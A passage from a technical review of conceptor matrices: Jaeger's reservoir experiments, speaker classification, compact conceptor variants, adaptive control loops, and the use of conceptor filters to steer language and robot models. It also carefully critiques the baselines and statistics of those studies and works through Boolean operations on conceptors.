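One solution is g = 0. The others are g = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4λ/q)), which exist only if q is at least 4λ. Jaeger found that nonzero gains below one half are unstable. With λ = 1, an axis with q = 5 can settle at 0.72, while an axis with q = 3 falls to zero. An ordinary conceptor would give these axes gains of 0.83 and 0.75. An autoconceptor therefore comes close to a hard projection and removes weak directions entirely, including any noise in them.

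Jaeger tested this with a network of 200 neurons and five signals, each a sum of two sine waves. After a run-in on the signal, the cue lasted 30 steps and the adjustment 10,000. During the adjustment he added noise as strong as the activations. He measured the error relative to the size of the signal, so an output of constant zero would score 1. The average error fell from about 0.40 after the cue to about 0.08 at the end of the adjustment.

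Jaeger loaded up to 100 of these sums of sine waves from one family, then cued the network with signals from the same family that he had not loaded. With few signals in memory, the network reproduced the loaded ones better than the new ones. As the number grew, recall of the loaded signals got worse and recall of the new ones got better, until the two were practically equal. In this "class learning effect", as he calls it, the connections come to represent the family instead of its individual members. The effect requires the family to be simple. With random signals whose periods ranged from three to nine steps, a 100-neuron network had an error of about 1 on new signals however many it had stored, and its error on stored signals approached 1 as it stored more.

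An autoconceptor can drift slowly away from the signal that cued it. In one simulation, Jaeger loaded a 50-neuron network with ten signals that formed a gradual transition between two five-step patterns, then cued it at 20 points along the transition. The 20 conceptors were almost evenly spaced at first, but after a million steps they had gathered at three points. We can't tell from one simulation how common this drift is.

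### Recognising a speaker

Conceptors can also classify signals without the network being loaded first. Jaeger used Japanese Vowels, a public dataset in which nine men pronounce the vowel pair /ae/ and the task is to identify the speaker. It has 30 training recordings per speaker and 370 test recordings. Each recording has 12 channels, which Jaeger resampled to four points in time.

He fed the recordings to a reservoir of only 10 neurons. For each recording he joined the four activations and the four inputs into one vector z of 4 × (10 + 12) = 88 numbers, and fitted a conceptor Cⱼ to the 30 vectors of each speaker. The score of a test recording for speaker j is

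zᵀCⱼz,

which multiplies the squared component of z along each axis by the gain of that axis and adds up the results. It is high if most of z lies along axes that Cⱼ passes. Jaeger calls this *positive evidence*.

The *negative evidence* comes from a second conceptor, which stands for "none of the other eight speakers". He built it from the other speakers' conceptors using logical operations defined in a later section. It has large gains where the other eight have small ones. He rescaled both kinds of evidence to a common range, averaged them and chose the speaker with the highest average.

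The table gives the average number of errors among the 370 test recordings, over 50 random reservoirs:

| Procedure | Positive evidence | Negative evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.5 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Refined | 8.4 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The refined procedure takes each speaker in turn, assumes the test recording is theirs, adds it to their 30 examples, and recomputes the conceptors before scoring. It made 3.4 errors, slightly fewer than the best result Jaeger knew of from other groups, which was about 4. His own earlier work had reached zero errors by combining 1,000 separately trained networks.

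It is doubtful how much of this is due to conceptors. A linear classifier trained on the same 88-number vectors made 5.1 errors. The basic conceptor method made 4.9, with a standard deviation of 0.85 across reservoirs, so the two are about equal. The refinement does better, but the linear classifier didn't have comparable access to the test recording. The practical advantage of conceptors is that adding a tenth speaker requires only that speaker's recordings, whereas most classifiers would have to be retrained on everyone's. Jaeger describes the study as a first demonstration that rests on many ad hoc choices.

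The test shows that the second-moment matrix of a speaker's vectors contains information about who is speaking, but it doesn't show that a network uses this information, because the scoring takes place outside the network and z includes the original recording.

### Smaller conceptors

The simplest way to reduce the resources a conceptor needs is to use a *diagonal conceptor*, which has a single gain per neuron. It can damp individual neurons but not combinations of them. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, where the cloud lies along the rising diagonal, both coordinates have the same average energy. A diagonal conceptor would therefore apply the same gain to both and miss the cloud's shape completely.

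*Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks with Improved Feature Conceptors* (Bervoets, 2025), a University of Groningen thesis supervised by Jaeger, reviews the work on diagonal conceptors. According to the thesis, De Jong showed in 2021 that diagonal conceptors can control periodic signals, chaotic attractors and human motion, and that they can also be mixed. However, they work over a narrower range of settings. De Jong's method also assigns random conceptors before loading begins, so signals can't be added one after another.

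*Random-feature conceptors*, which Jaeger proposed in 2014, recover some of the lost flexibility. The network first measures its activation r along M fixed random directions f₁ to f_M, where M is larger than N. It multiplies each measurement by its own gain cᵢ and projects the results back to the N neurons through another fixed matrix. Each gain follows the usual formula with a single number in place of a matrix:

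cᵢ = E / (E + λ),

where E is the average squared value of the i-th feature after its gain has been applied. Among 500 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, some will lie close to the long axes of a cloud and others close to the short ones, so a set of 500 gains can approximate a full conceptor.

Jaeger developed this version mainly to answer the objection that conceptor matrices are biologically implausible, because updating one entry of the matrix requires information from neurons that the corresponding connection doesn't join. The update for cᵢ uses only the activity of feature i. It also allows a much higher learning rate, 0.5, where the matrix version often allowed no more than 0.01.

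With 100 neurons and 500 features, the network retrieved the four standard signals about as accurately as with full matrices, while storing 500 numbers per signal instead of 10,000. With only 100 features, it still worked but became sensitive to the settings. In the 500-feature network, the two projection matrices add 100,000 numbers and replace the 10,000 original connections, so total storage is smaller only for about ten or more signals, unless a program regenerates the random directions when needed.

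Bervoets replaces the random directions with the principal components of the activations, and reports better stability and accuracy. This is plausible, because with random directions many features cover parts of the space where the activations vary little. The drawback is that the directions now depend on the data.

Jaeger also used random-feature conceptors to recognise and clean up a signal at the same time. He stacked three networks, each loaded with the four standard signals, and fed the lowest one a signal mixed with noise twice as strong. The top network maintained a weight for each of the four possible signals and sent the corresponding conceptor down to the layers below. The system settled on the right signal and produced an almost clean version of it, faster and more accurately than a linear filter that used the last 2,600 input values. However, once the upper layers rely entirely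 on their own conceptor, they can generate a clean copy of the wrong signal.

### Adapting to new conditions and damage

A conceptor fitted in advance stays the same when the network around it changes. Pourcel and colleagues therefore combine a stored conceptor with the online rule. At each step, their *conceptor control loop* estimates the conceptor C of the network's current activity and moves it part of the way towards a target:

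C_adapt = C + β(C_target − C).

The network then runs with C_adapt as its filter. The target can be the conceptor of one signal or a mixture of two.

The loop extended the range of interpolation. With the same network and training waves, the amplitude stayed much steadier and the period rose smoothly from 20 to 35 steps. When Pourcel and colleagues lengthened the second wave's period, interpolation worked up to 47.5 steps and failed at 50. The connections and output weights were the same as with a fixed mixture, so the network already stored enough information to produce the intermediate waves. The fixed mixture failed at 35 because the averaged matrix didn't keep the network producing them.

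Their second test used motion capture of a person running, recorded as 94 measurements over 161 time steps, or two cycles of the movement. A network of 1,500 neurons learned to continue the movement on its own. Pourcel and colleagues then set 200 randomly chosen neurons permanently to zero. With a fixed conceptor, the animated figure froze in one position in about half of ten trials. With the control loop, the figure kept running, though somewhat more slowly than before the damage. The control loop also gave a lower average error in the trials where the figure kept moving with both methods. With 700 neurons removed, the network did not sustain a regular cycle in any trial.

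The frozen conceptor still described the right region of the state space, but the damaged connections no longer moved the activations through it. A fixed conceptor that selects a behaviour in one network may therefore fail to do so after the weights change.

In the third test, the network continued to receive input, but Pourcel and colleagues scaled the signal down by a factor of 0.3 after training. They stacked four copies of a 50-neuron network as layers, each with 200 random features and its own control loop. Each layer pushed its activity towards the conceptor of the undistorted signal and passed the result to the layer above. The error fell from layer to layer, and the top layer came much closer to the original signal than the bottom one. Without the control loops, the same four layers did not correct the distortion.

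## Steering language models by filtering activations

To steer a language model with a conceptor, an experimenter fits C to activations from one layer, then uses it to change that layer's activations each time the model runs. The later layers were not trained on filtered activations, so the effect depends on how far the filter moves an activation as well as which axes it favours. Researchers have proposed several rules for changing the activations.

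### Operations that use the conceptor

In the table, x is the component of an activation h along an axis with gain g. In the last column, c and d are the components of a reference point and of a second activation along the same axis.

| Operation | New activation h′ | Component along the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | βCh | βg·x |
| Interpolation | (1 − β)h + βCh | [1 − β(1 − g)]·x |
| Centred filtering | c + C(h − c) | g·x + (1 − g)·c |
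| Amplification | h + tC(h − c) | x + t·g·(x − c) |
| Transplant | h + C(d − h) | (1 − g)·x + g·d |

Postmus and Abreu used the *replacement* rule. At β = 2, axes with gains above 0.5 grow and the others shrink, but no value of β restores a direction that is absent from the fitting examples.

*Interpolation* adds β times the filtered activation to 1 − β times the original, with β between 0 and 1. This multiplies every component by a factor between 1 − β and 1, so no component can grow. At β = 0.6, even a component along a direction absent from the examples keeps 40% of its size.

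*Centred filtering*, used for conceptors fitted around a reference point c, replaces an activation h with Ch + (I − C)c. This is the plain filter plus a fixed vector, so it includes a form of additive steering. It also pulls activations towards c along the axes where C has small gains.

*Amplification* keeps the whole activation and pushes it away from c along the strong axes. If c lies halfway between positive and negative sentiment, positive inputs become more positive and negative inputs more negative. Adding a fixed vector can't do this, because it moves every input the same way.

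*A conceptor by any other name* proposes the *transplant*, which replaces the filtered part of an activation with the filtered part of a donor activation d from another text. With a conceptor fitted to vectors for many personas, a donor text by a pirate would supply the persona, while the original activation would keep its topic and language. The post contains no experiments, so nobody has shown that the conceptor's axes separate persona from topic well enough for this.

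To compare the rules, suppose C has gains of 0.8 and 0.2 along the two coordinate axes and the activation is (1, 1). Replacement at β = 2 gives (1.6, 0.4), interpolation at β = 0.6 gives (0.88, 0.52), and amplification with c at the origin and t = 1 gives (1.8, 1.2). A transplant from the donor (−2, 3) gives (−1.4, 1.4), which is close to the donor on the high-gain axis and to the original on the low-gain axis.

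Most transformers normalise an activation before passing it to attention and the feed-forward network, which removes its overall length. These parts therefore respond mainly to the ratio between components, which is 4 to 1 after replacement, about 1.7 to 1 after interpolation and 1.5 to 1 after amplification. Interpolation can thus strengthen a concept without enlarging any component. The length still matters in the residual stream, because later layers add their updates to the activation, and a shorter activation contributes less to the sum.

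### Whether a filter can do what addition does

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues claim that a conceptor can achieve any effect that additive steering can. They infer this from the finding that, for sentiment in the Gemma models, the ten strongest axes of a conceptor fitted to both poles contain at least 95% of the squared length of the mean difference δ. But the claim doesn't follow, because a conceptor can contain a direction without moving activations along it.

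Suppose four sentences have activations with a sentiment coordinate and a topic coordinate. The positive sentences are at (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and the negative ones are at (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). At α = 1, the conceptor has a gain of 0.8 for sentiment and 0.2 for topic. The difference between the positive and negative means is (4, 0), which lies entirely along the sentiment axis, the stronger of the two.

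Replacement moves a neutral sentence at (0, 1) to (0, 0.2β), so its sentiment stays at zero for every β. Adding half of δ moves it to (2, 1), where its sentiment matches that of the positive examples. A mildly negative sentence at (−1, 1) stays negative under replacement, while the same addition moves it to (1, 1). Here only addition can supply a sentiment component that is missing or reverse the sign of an existing one.

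An uncentred filter can indirectly add something new to an activation, because all activations at a layer tend to share a large common component. Suppose the first coordinate measures this component and the second measures how strongly the model is set to produce antonyms. Prompts that demonstrate antonyms lie at (10, 2), and a new prompt without demonstrations lies at (10, 0). The conceptor's one strong axis points along (10, 2), tilted slightly from the common component. At α = 1 the filter maps (10, 0) to about (9.5, 1.9), so the new prompt gains nearly the full antonym component.

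The filter still only rescales activations along its own axis, but this axis mixes the common component with the task component. The effect resembles adding a vector, except that the data determine the vector's direction and its size relative to the common component. If the conceptor is fitted to both poles, the axis tilts towards their average, so this effect could make text more emotional in general but would not favour positive over negative.

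Two different activations can sometimes produce the same text, so a filter may match addition on a particular task. The geometry does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

### Single functions in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

Postmus and Abreu were the first to steer a language model with conceptors. They tested whether a conceptor could make a model carry out a simple function, such as giving the antonym of a word, without any instruction or example in the prompt.

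For each function, they built 100 prompts of ten input–output pairs with the last output missing, as in "hot:cold, old:". They recorded the activation at the final colon, where the model is about to answer, and fitted one uncentred conceptor per layer. They then gave the model 1,000 new prompts, each a single word and a colon, and filtered the activation at one layer. They took the most probable next token, which counted as correct if it matched the first token of the right output. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

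The table gives the best accuracy in GPT-J over all layers and settings. Mean-centred addition first subtracts the average activation for general text from the steering vector.

| Function | Addition | Mean-centred addition | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 21% | 31% | 52% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 64% | 82% |
| English to French | 19% | 34% | 59% |
| Present to past tense | 70% | 83% | 92% |
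| Capitalisation | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The conceptor also beat plain addition on every function in GPT-NeoX. Both methods worked best at similar layers, mostly 12 to 14 in GPT-J and around 15 in GPT-NeoX.

The search favoured the conceptor, because Postmus and Abreu tried 24 settings for it at each layer (four apertures at six strengths each) but only eight strengths for addition, then reported the best result for each method. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the reported result. But each accuracy was measured on 5,000 outputs, so chance should account for no more than a few percentage points, and the conceptor leads mean-centred addition by 21 points on antonyms and 18 on capitals. The best strengths for addition were between 2 and 4, well inside the range searched, so a wider search would probably not have closed the gap.

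With 100 fitting prompts, the filter passes at most 100 of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, yet the model still names the right capital four times out of five. The tilted axis described above may explain part of this, since a word followed by a colon shares much with the prompts used for fitting. The filter also removes activity that would have led the model to write something else after the colon, whereas adding a vector leaves that activity in place. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. A useful control would be to delete everything outside the 100 dimensions and then add the mean-centred vector.

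All of these tasks end after one token, so a filter that damaged the model's grammar or its memory of the conversation could still score well. Postmus and Abreu say the effect on general capabilities is an open question.

### Sentiment, politics and depression in longer answers

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered whole answers from Gemma-2-2B-IT and Gemma-2-9B-IT. For each of three concepts (sentiment, political leaning and depression), they fitted conceptors to 100 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair from each pole of the concept. A classifier then scored each answer for the concept. They measured the *win ratio*, the share of prompts on which the steered answer scored higher than the unsteered one.

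In one of their examples, the question was whether humans should value sentiment or logic more. The unsteered model's answer was logic. With the sentiment conceptor, its answer was sentiment, and the text discussed joy, sadness, anger and love. The conceptor moved the answer towards emotion as a subject rather than towards positive or negative sentiment.

They also compared five design choices. The effect size in the table is a rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if neither option tends to beat the other and 1 if one always does. A value of 0.38 means a randomly chosen setting with the better option beats a randomly chosen setting with the other about 69% of the time.

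| Design choice | Options | Median win ratio, sentiment | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining C and h | Interpolation / replacement | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Timing | Once / at every generated token | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Place | Attention output / residual stream | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Tokens steered | Last / all | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Activations for fitting | Sentence average / last token | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.08 |

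The medians are for Gemma-2-2B-IT, and the effect sizes cover all three concepts. The choice between sentence averages and last tokens made no significant difference. The best settings reached 0.82, but a typical setting beat the unsteered model on only about half the prompts, even though the extreme strengths that make the model collapse were excluded from the comparison.

The first comparison with additive steering used 50 prompts and took each method's best setting at each layer. Conceptors reached win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 at most layers of the smaller model, while the additive baselines stayed near 0.50 to 0.62. But conceptors were tried with 63 combinations of aperture and strength, and each baseline with only four strengths. With 50 prompts, the win ratio of a setting that does nothing useful has a standard deviation of about 0.07 around 0.5. If such settings were independent, the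 best of 63 would average about 0.67 and the best of four about 0.57, so luck could explain a good part of the gap.

The test on 500 separate prompts is better evidence:

| Model | Method | Sentiment | Politics | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | Conceptor | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Best baseline | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Conceptor | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| | Best baseline | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

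With 500 prompts, the random error of each ratio is about 0.02. The leads on sentiment in both models and on politics in the larger model are clearly bigger than this. The other three leads, of 0.02 to 0.04, could be noise.

#### The choice of baselines

This study used two baselines. Addition adds the average activation of all 200 sentences, positive and negative together. DiffMean subtracts the average for random sentences from that pooled average. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose these instead of the usual difference between poles, μ₊ − μ₋, because they wanted to strengthen the concept without favouring a pole, and a vector from negative to positive would suppress negative answers.

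That is a reasonable aim, but pooling cancels most of what separates the poles. In the example with four sentences, the pooled average is the origin, so Addition would do nothing. The results therefore show that filtering works better than adding a pooled average, but not that it works better than standard contrastive steering, which has a different goal.

#### Broken output

The introduction to *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* reports that conceptors produced degenerate output in 13% of configurations, against 58% for addition. A configuration counts as degenerate if its answers are on average more than twice as long as the unsteered model's, which usually means that the model repeats itself until it runs out of space. The complete figures are less favourable:

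| Method | Degenerate configurations |
|---|---|
| Conceptor, interpolation | 13% |
| DiffMean | 30% |
| Conceptor, replacement | 38% |
| Addition | 58% |

The 13% failure rate applies only to interpolation. Replacement has higher median win ratios, but it broke the output more often than DiffMean did, so neither interpolation nor replacement has both the low failure rate and the higher median win ratios.

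These rates also depend on which strengths the experimenters tried. Interpolation can't enlarge an activation and was tried only at strengths up to 0.8, while replacement went up to a factor of 10 and the baselines added up to five times their vector. A fairer test would compare failure rates at settings that change the concept equally. The results at the best settings suggest how such a test would turn out for the two conceptor rules. On sentiment, interpolation reached 0.80 and replacement 0.82, so interpolation, the safer rule, lost little when carefully tuned. On politics the difference was larger, 0.68 against 0.74.

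#### Multiple-choice questions

Another test avoids the problem of broken text. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-IT 300 multiple-choice questions, such as what the government's top priority should be, and read its choices from the probabilities of the four answer letters. Each question had one left-leaning answer, one right-leaning answer and two neutral ones. Without steering, the model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time and the right-leaning one 22% of the time. With the political conceptor, the left-leaning share rose to 84%, the right-leaning share fell to about 16%, and neutral answers disappeared.

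When the prompt told the model that it was a Republican, 50% of its unsteered answers were left and 44% were right. The conceptor raised these shares to 54% and 46%, again with no neutral answers. One would expect this from a filter that rescales what is already there. It made the model more political but didn't let the user choose the side.

### Strengthening what an input expresses

The geometry paper includes a generation test designed for this behaviour. The model receives a short text, such as a positive review or a sad statement, and should continue it with a stronger version of the same feeling or position. The test runs five models on 596 inputs each: 200 reviews, 200 political statements and 196 texts about depression or wellbeing.

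To fit the conceptors, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues paired training inputs with responses that strengthened them. They put eight such pairs in front of each new input and recorded the activation just before the model would begin its response. The filter is centred on the average c of these activations, and its output is blended with the original:

h′ = (1 − β)h + β[c + C(h − c)].

A "rank-one" version keeps only the strongest axis of C. The controls include the usual difference between poles, which the earlier study left out. During the test, the steered models received the input without demonstrations, and the filter acted at every generated token.

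The language model GPT-6-Luna compared each steered response with the unsteered one. It didn't know which was which, and it saw each pair in both orders. Its instructions were to prefer any noticeably stronger expression of the target, however small. The figures are win rates in per cent, averaged over the five models:

| Method | Average | Positive / negative | Left / right | Depression / wellbeing |
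|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conceptor | 47.1 | 55.5 / 47.2 | 40.2 / 32.5 | 48.2 / 58.8 |
| Rank-one conceptor | 50.1 | 58.4 / 52.5 | 41.3 / 34.8 | 52.0 / 61.4 |
| Adding the mean difference | 13.4 | 16.3 / 12.9 | 13.7 / 10.7 | 13.7 / 13.3 |
| Adding the pooled mean | 14.4 | 15.0 / 15.8 | 15.4 / 11.7 | 12.9 / 15.6 |
| Amplifying along the mean difference | 11.8 | 11.0 / 11.0 | 13.5 / 8.8 | 10.9 / 15.5 |
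| Instruction in the prompt | 74.4 | 83.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 67.9 | 90.6 / 50.2 |
| Instruction and eight examples | 75.1 | 79.8 / 86.7 | 45.8 / 63.5 | 91.3 / 83.7 |

Both conceptor filters beat all three mean-based controls in every model and for every pole. The rank-one filter did slightly better than the full one on average, so the full filter's extra axes brought no visible benefit here. Prompting the model for a stronger response worked far better than either filter, except on wellbeing, where the full filter won 58.8% of comparisons and prompting won 50.2%.

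A win rate near 50% needs careful interpretation because ties count as non-wins. An intervention that changed the text noticeably but at random would win about half the comparisons, since the judge would have to pick one response each time. An intervention too weak to change the text would mostly tie and win almost no comparisons. The gap between 47% and 13% could therefore mean that the filters strengthen the target more often, or just that they change the text more often. The share of losses would distinguish these explanations, but the published tables include only wins.

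Rates clearly above 50% are more informative, since they mean wins outnumber losses. For the full filter, the 95% interval lies entirely above 50% in six of the 30 combinations of model and pole. Four of the six are positive sentiment and wellbeing in Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, the filter won only 24.5% of comparisons on left-leaning inputs and 21.5% on right-leaning ones. So the filter seems to strengthen the intended expression for some concepts and models, but the average over all of them gives little information about direction.

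The controls also look suspiciously weak. The mean difference points from one pole to the other, so at an effective strength it should help one pole and harm the other. But its win rates were 16.3% for positive sentiment and 12.9% for negative, which suggests that the vector often made no visible difference. The appendix on the test describes every operation but gives no steering strengths, so readers can't check whether the additions were too small.

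Some of the effect may also come from the centre c rather than the shape of the conceptor. The centre is the average activation of a model that has just seen eight examples of strengthened text and is about to produce one more. The blended filter pulls every activation towards this average, and in the rank-one version, the filtered part keeps the input's deviation from c along only one axis. Adding the pooled mean doesn't rule out this explanation, because it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. A control that applies the same blend without a conceptor, (1 − β)h + βc, is missing.

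### Where the fitted activations come from

Where an experimenter reads the activations may matter as much as the steering operation. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) studied this for additive steering by keeping the intervention the same and changing only the text and token positions used to build the vector. The target behaviors ranged from mentioning a particular object to adopting a style or refusing a request. An output counted as a success only if it showed the target behavior and remained readable.

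Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt, just before the model answers, succeeded 48% of the time on average across three models. Vectors averaged over finished answers that already showed the behaviour succeeded 20% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that it is better to take vectors from a state in which the model is about to do something than from one that reflects what is already in the text.

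This study did not include conceptors, but the conceptor experiments differ in the same way. Postmus and Abreu take activations at the colon before the answer, and the generation test uses those at the position before the response. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* uses pairs of finished statements. It found that sentence averages and last tokens work equally well, but that comparison did not include the position before an answer. Fitting a sentiment conceptor at that position would be an easy way to find out whether the weak results on politics and depression come from the filter or from the activations.

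### Steering robot models

Researchers have also applied conceptor filters to robots. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written command and produces movements. It usually joins a pretrained vision-language model to a smaller network, called the action expert, that generates the movements. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) suspected that the vision-language model often represents the task well but the action expert fails to use this information, so they filter activations in the action expert.

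They let the robot attempt a task 15 times and label each attempt a success or a failure. They fit one centred conceptor to the activations from each group, then use the logical operations described in the next section to combine the two into a filter that favours axes found in successes but not in failures. They apply this filter at run time by interpolation. The model generates a movement by refining noise in steps, and in some variants they fit a separate filter for each step. They choose the settings on the same 15 attempts and test on 30 new ones with different object positions.

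The tests covered three simulated benchmarks and three tasks on a real robot: opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. Miao and colleagues report that success rates rose by an average of more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on the real robot. The filters that used both successes and failures also beat additive steering, steering with individual learned features, and fine-tuning on the same 15 attempts.

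These are large effects, and success at closing a microwave is easier to judge than the strength of a sentiment. The additive steering baseline is the standard contrastive one, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the May 2026 language study. But the real-robot result comes from 15 trials per task. On two of the simulated benchmarks, fully trained models hardly ever fail, so Miao and colleagues used early training checkpoints, which failed often enough to provide examples. On the third, two fully trained models still failed often enough to test. Robot control also suits a filter better than text generation does, because some of these models refine a movement over several passes, each starting from the result of the last, so the filter can act repeatedly on the same movement.

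Adding a single vector has since produced gains of similar size. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell successful attempts from failed ones and used a probe's weights as the steering vector. They tested a fully trained model, π0.5, on 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar scenes or object positions, and its average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. The average success rate of a robot model with a different design rose from 35.4% to 55.4%.

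Lei and colleagues point out that COAST mainly addresses imperfect models on familiar kinds of task, whereas they test fully trained models on altered tasks. The two sets of gains therefore can't be used to rank the methods, but they do make it harder to argue that robot steering needs a multi-dimensional filter. Lei and colleagues also had to choose the sign of the vector by experiment, because performance on some tasks improved when they pushed activations in the direction that the probe associated with failure. Evidently, pushing activations in a direction that predicts success doesn't always cause success.

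RoboIRS comes from a separate group but tests a different method, so it does not replicate the conceptor results. Miao and Ungar, who worked on COAST, also co-wrote both 2026 papers by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues. Postmus and Abreu worked independently of them, but used other models, single-token tasks and conceptors fitted to one function at a time, so neither group's language results confirm the other's. The comparisons on text are also narrow. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* discusses several newer methods but tests conceptors only against the two pooled additions. One of those newer methods, from 2024, transforms activations to match both the mean and the covariance of a target group. It would be a harder comparison, because it uses the same information about the shape of the cloud as conceptors do and can also move the cloud's centre.

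## Combining and excluding concepts with Boolean operations

Suppose one conceptor captures political text and another captures emotional text. An experimenter may want a filter for text that is both, or for text that is emotional but not political. Jaeger gave rules for building such filters from the two matrices alone, without the activations. He named the rules AND, OR and NOT after the operators of Boolean logic.

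### What each operation means for the data

OR stands for merging two sets of activations. Jaeger adds their second-moment matrices and computes a conceptor from the sum, with the same λ as before:

C₁ OR C₂ = (R₁ + R₂)(R₁ + R₂ + λI)⁻¹.

An axis gets a high gain if either set of activations extends far along it. Because R = λC(I − C)⁻¹, we can compute R₁ and R₂ from the two conceptors without keeping the original activations.

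NOT replaces every gain g with 1 − g:

NOT C = I − C.

On an axis where R has eigenvalue r, NOT C has gain 1 − r/(r + λ) = λ/(r + λ). A conceptor would have the same gain on an axis with eigenvalue λ²/r. NOT C is therefore the conceptor of hypothetical data with second-moment matrix λ²R⁻¹, which extend far along the axes where the real data do not.

AND follows from these two through de Morgan's law, by which "a and b" means the same as "not (not a or not b)". The two inner negations give λ²R₁⁻¹ and λ²R₂⁻¹, OR adds them, and the outer negation inverts the sum and multiplies it by λ². The factors of λ² cancel and leave (R₁⁻¹ + R₂⁻¹)⁻¹. Since C⁻¹ = I + λR⁻¹, the conceptor of that matrix is

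C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹.

If two conceptors share their axes, the arithmetic is simple. The ratio g/(1 − g), which we can call the odds of an axis, equals r/λ. OR adds the odds, and AND adds their reciprocals. Take C₁ with gains of 0.8 and 0.2, whose odds are 4 and 0.25, and C₂ with gains of 0.5 and 0.5, whose odds are 1 and 1:

| Filter | Gain on axis 1 | Gain on axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.80 | 0.20 |
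| C₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| NOT C₁ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C₁ OR C₂ | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| C₁ AND C₂ | 0.44 | 0.17 |

On the first axis, OR adds the odds to get 4 + 1 = 5, which gives a gain of 5/6. AND adds the reciprocal odds to get 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which gives a gain of 1/(1 + 1.25) = 1/2.25.

To get negative evidence in speaker recognition, Jaeger used these rules to join the conceptors of the other eight speakers with OR and negate the result. He also proves that changing the apertures of two conceptors by the same factor and then combining them gives the same filter as combining them first and changing the aperture afterwards. An experimenter can therefore tune the aperture of a finished AND or OR. If the two apertures differ from the start, the conceptor with the wider aperture has more influence on OR, because OR adds the odds r/λ. The conceptor with the narrower aperture has more influence on AND,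 because AND adds the reciprocals of the odds.

Postmus and Abreu reproduce these definitions with two errors. They print de Morgan's law as a AND b = NOT (a OR b), which omits the inner negations, so the right side means "neither a nor b". They also give the data matrix for NOT as R⁻¹ at every aperture, but it should be λ²R⁻¹, or α⁻⁴R⁻¹, which equals R⁻¹ only at α = 1. At α = 0.05, an axis with r = 400 has a gain of 0.5 both before and after negation, but the printed matrix gives about 0.000006 after negation. Their direct formulas, I − C for NOT and the one above for AND, are correct.

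### Matrices that have no inverse

The formula for AND needs C₁⁻¹ and C₂⁻¹, which don't exist if any gain is zero. A conceptor fitted to 200 sentences in 2,304 dimensions has at least 2,104 zero gains, so this is the normal case in language models. Jaeger replaces the zeros with a small number δ, applies the formula, and lets δ shrink to zero. The limit is

C₁ AND C₂ = (P(C₁† + C₂† − I)P)†.

Here P is the orthogonal projection onto the intersection of the spans of the two sets of examples, and † is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and keeps the others at zero. OR doesn't have this problem with fitted conceptors, because it adds R₁ and R₂ without inverting either.

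The limit is mathematically sound, but with few examples it makes AND almost useless. Two 200-dimensional subspaces of a 2,304-dimensional space normally meet only at the origin, even if many of their axes are nearly parallel, so the exact AND of two filters fitted to separate sets of 200 sentences is the zero matrix. The same is true of two filters fitted to 100 prompts each in GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions.

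A computer program can still return a result that differs from the exact AND. For example, if two filters in a plane each pass one line with a gain of 1, and the lines are 10 degrees apart, their exact AND is zero. If the program replaces the zero gains with 0.01 to make the matrices invertible, the AND it computes has a gain of 0.40 along the direction halfway between the lines. With 0.0001, the gain is 0.007. Postmus and Abreu, and the May 2026 study by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, give the formula with ordinary inverses, which is undefined for matrices with zero gains, so what their AND filters pass depends on how the software treated the zeros.

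"A but not B", written C₁ AND NOT C₂, avoids this problem. NOT C₂ has a gain of 1 in every direction that the second set of examples lacks, so the combination can use the whole span of the first set. On a shared axis where C₁ has a gain of 0.8, the combined gain stays at 0.8 if C₂ has a gain of 0 and falls to 0.10 if C₂ has a gain of 0.9.

### Which laws of logic survive

Many laws of Boolean logic also hold for conceptors. Jaeger proves that the order and grouping of terms in an AND or an OR don't affect the result, that two negations cancel, and that both of de Morgan's laws hold. The zero matrix behaves like "false" and the identity matrix like "true": C OR 0 = C, C AND I = C, C AND 0 = 0, and C OR I = I.

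Other laws fail when gains lie between 0 and 1. In logic, "a and a" is just a, but 0.8 AND 0.8 gives 0.67, and 0.8 OR 0.8 gives 0.89. "A and not a" should always be false, but the negation of 0.8 is 0.2, and 0.8 AND 0.2 gives 0.19 instead of 0. The error is largest for a gain of 0.5, where a third of the signal remains. "A or not a" should always be true, but 0.8 OR 0.2 gives 0.81 instead of 1.

C OR C does not equal C because OR adds the two correlation matrices. This doubles R, which has the same effect as multiplying the aperture by √2. Strock, Rougier and Hinaut (2020), in *Transfer between long-term and short-term memory using Conceptors*, propose a weighted average instead, βR₁ + (1 − β)R₂, with β between 0 and 1. For AND, they average the inverses of the conceptors in the same way. Each operation then returns C when both inputs are C. If β is the first dataset's share of all the examples,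 their OR also gives exactly the conceptor of the combined dataset.

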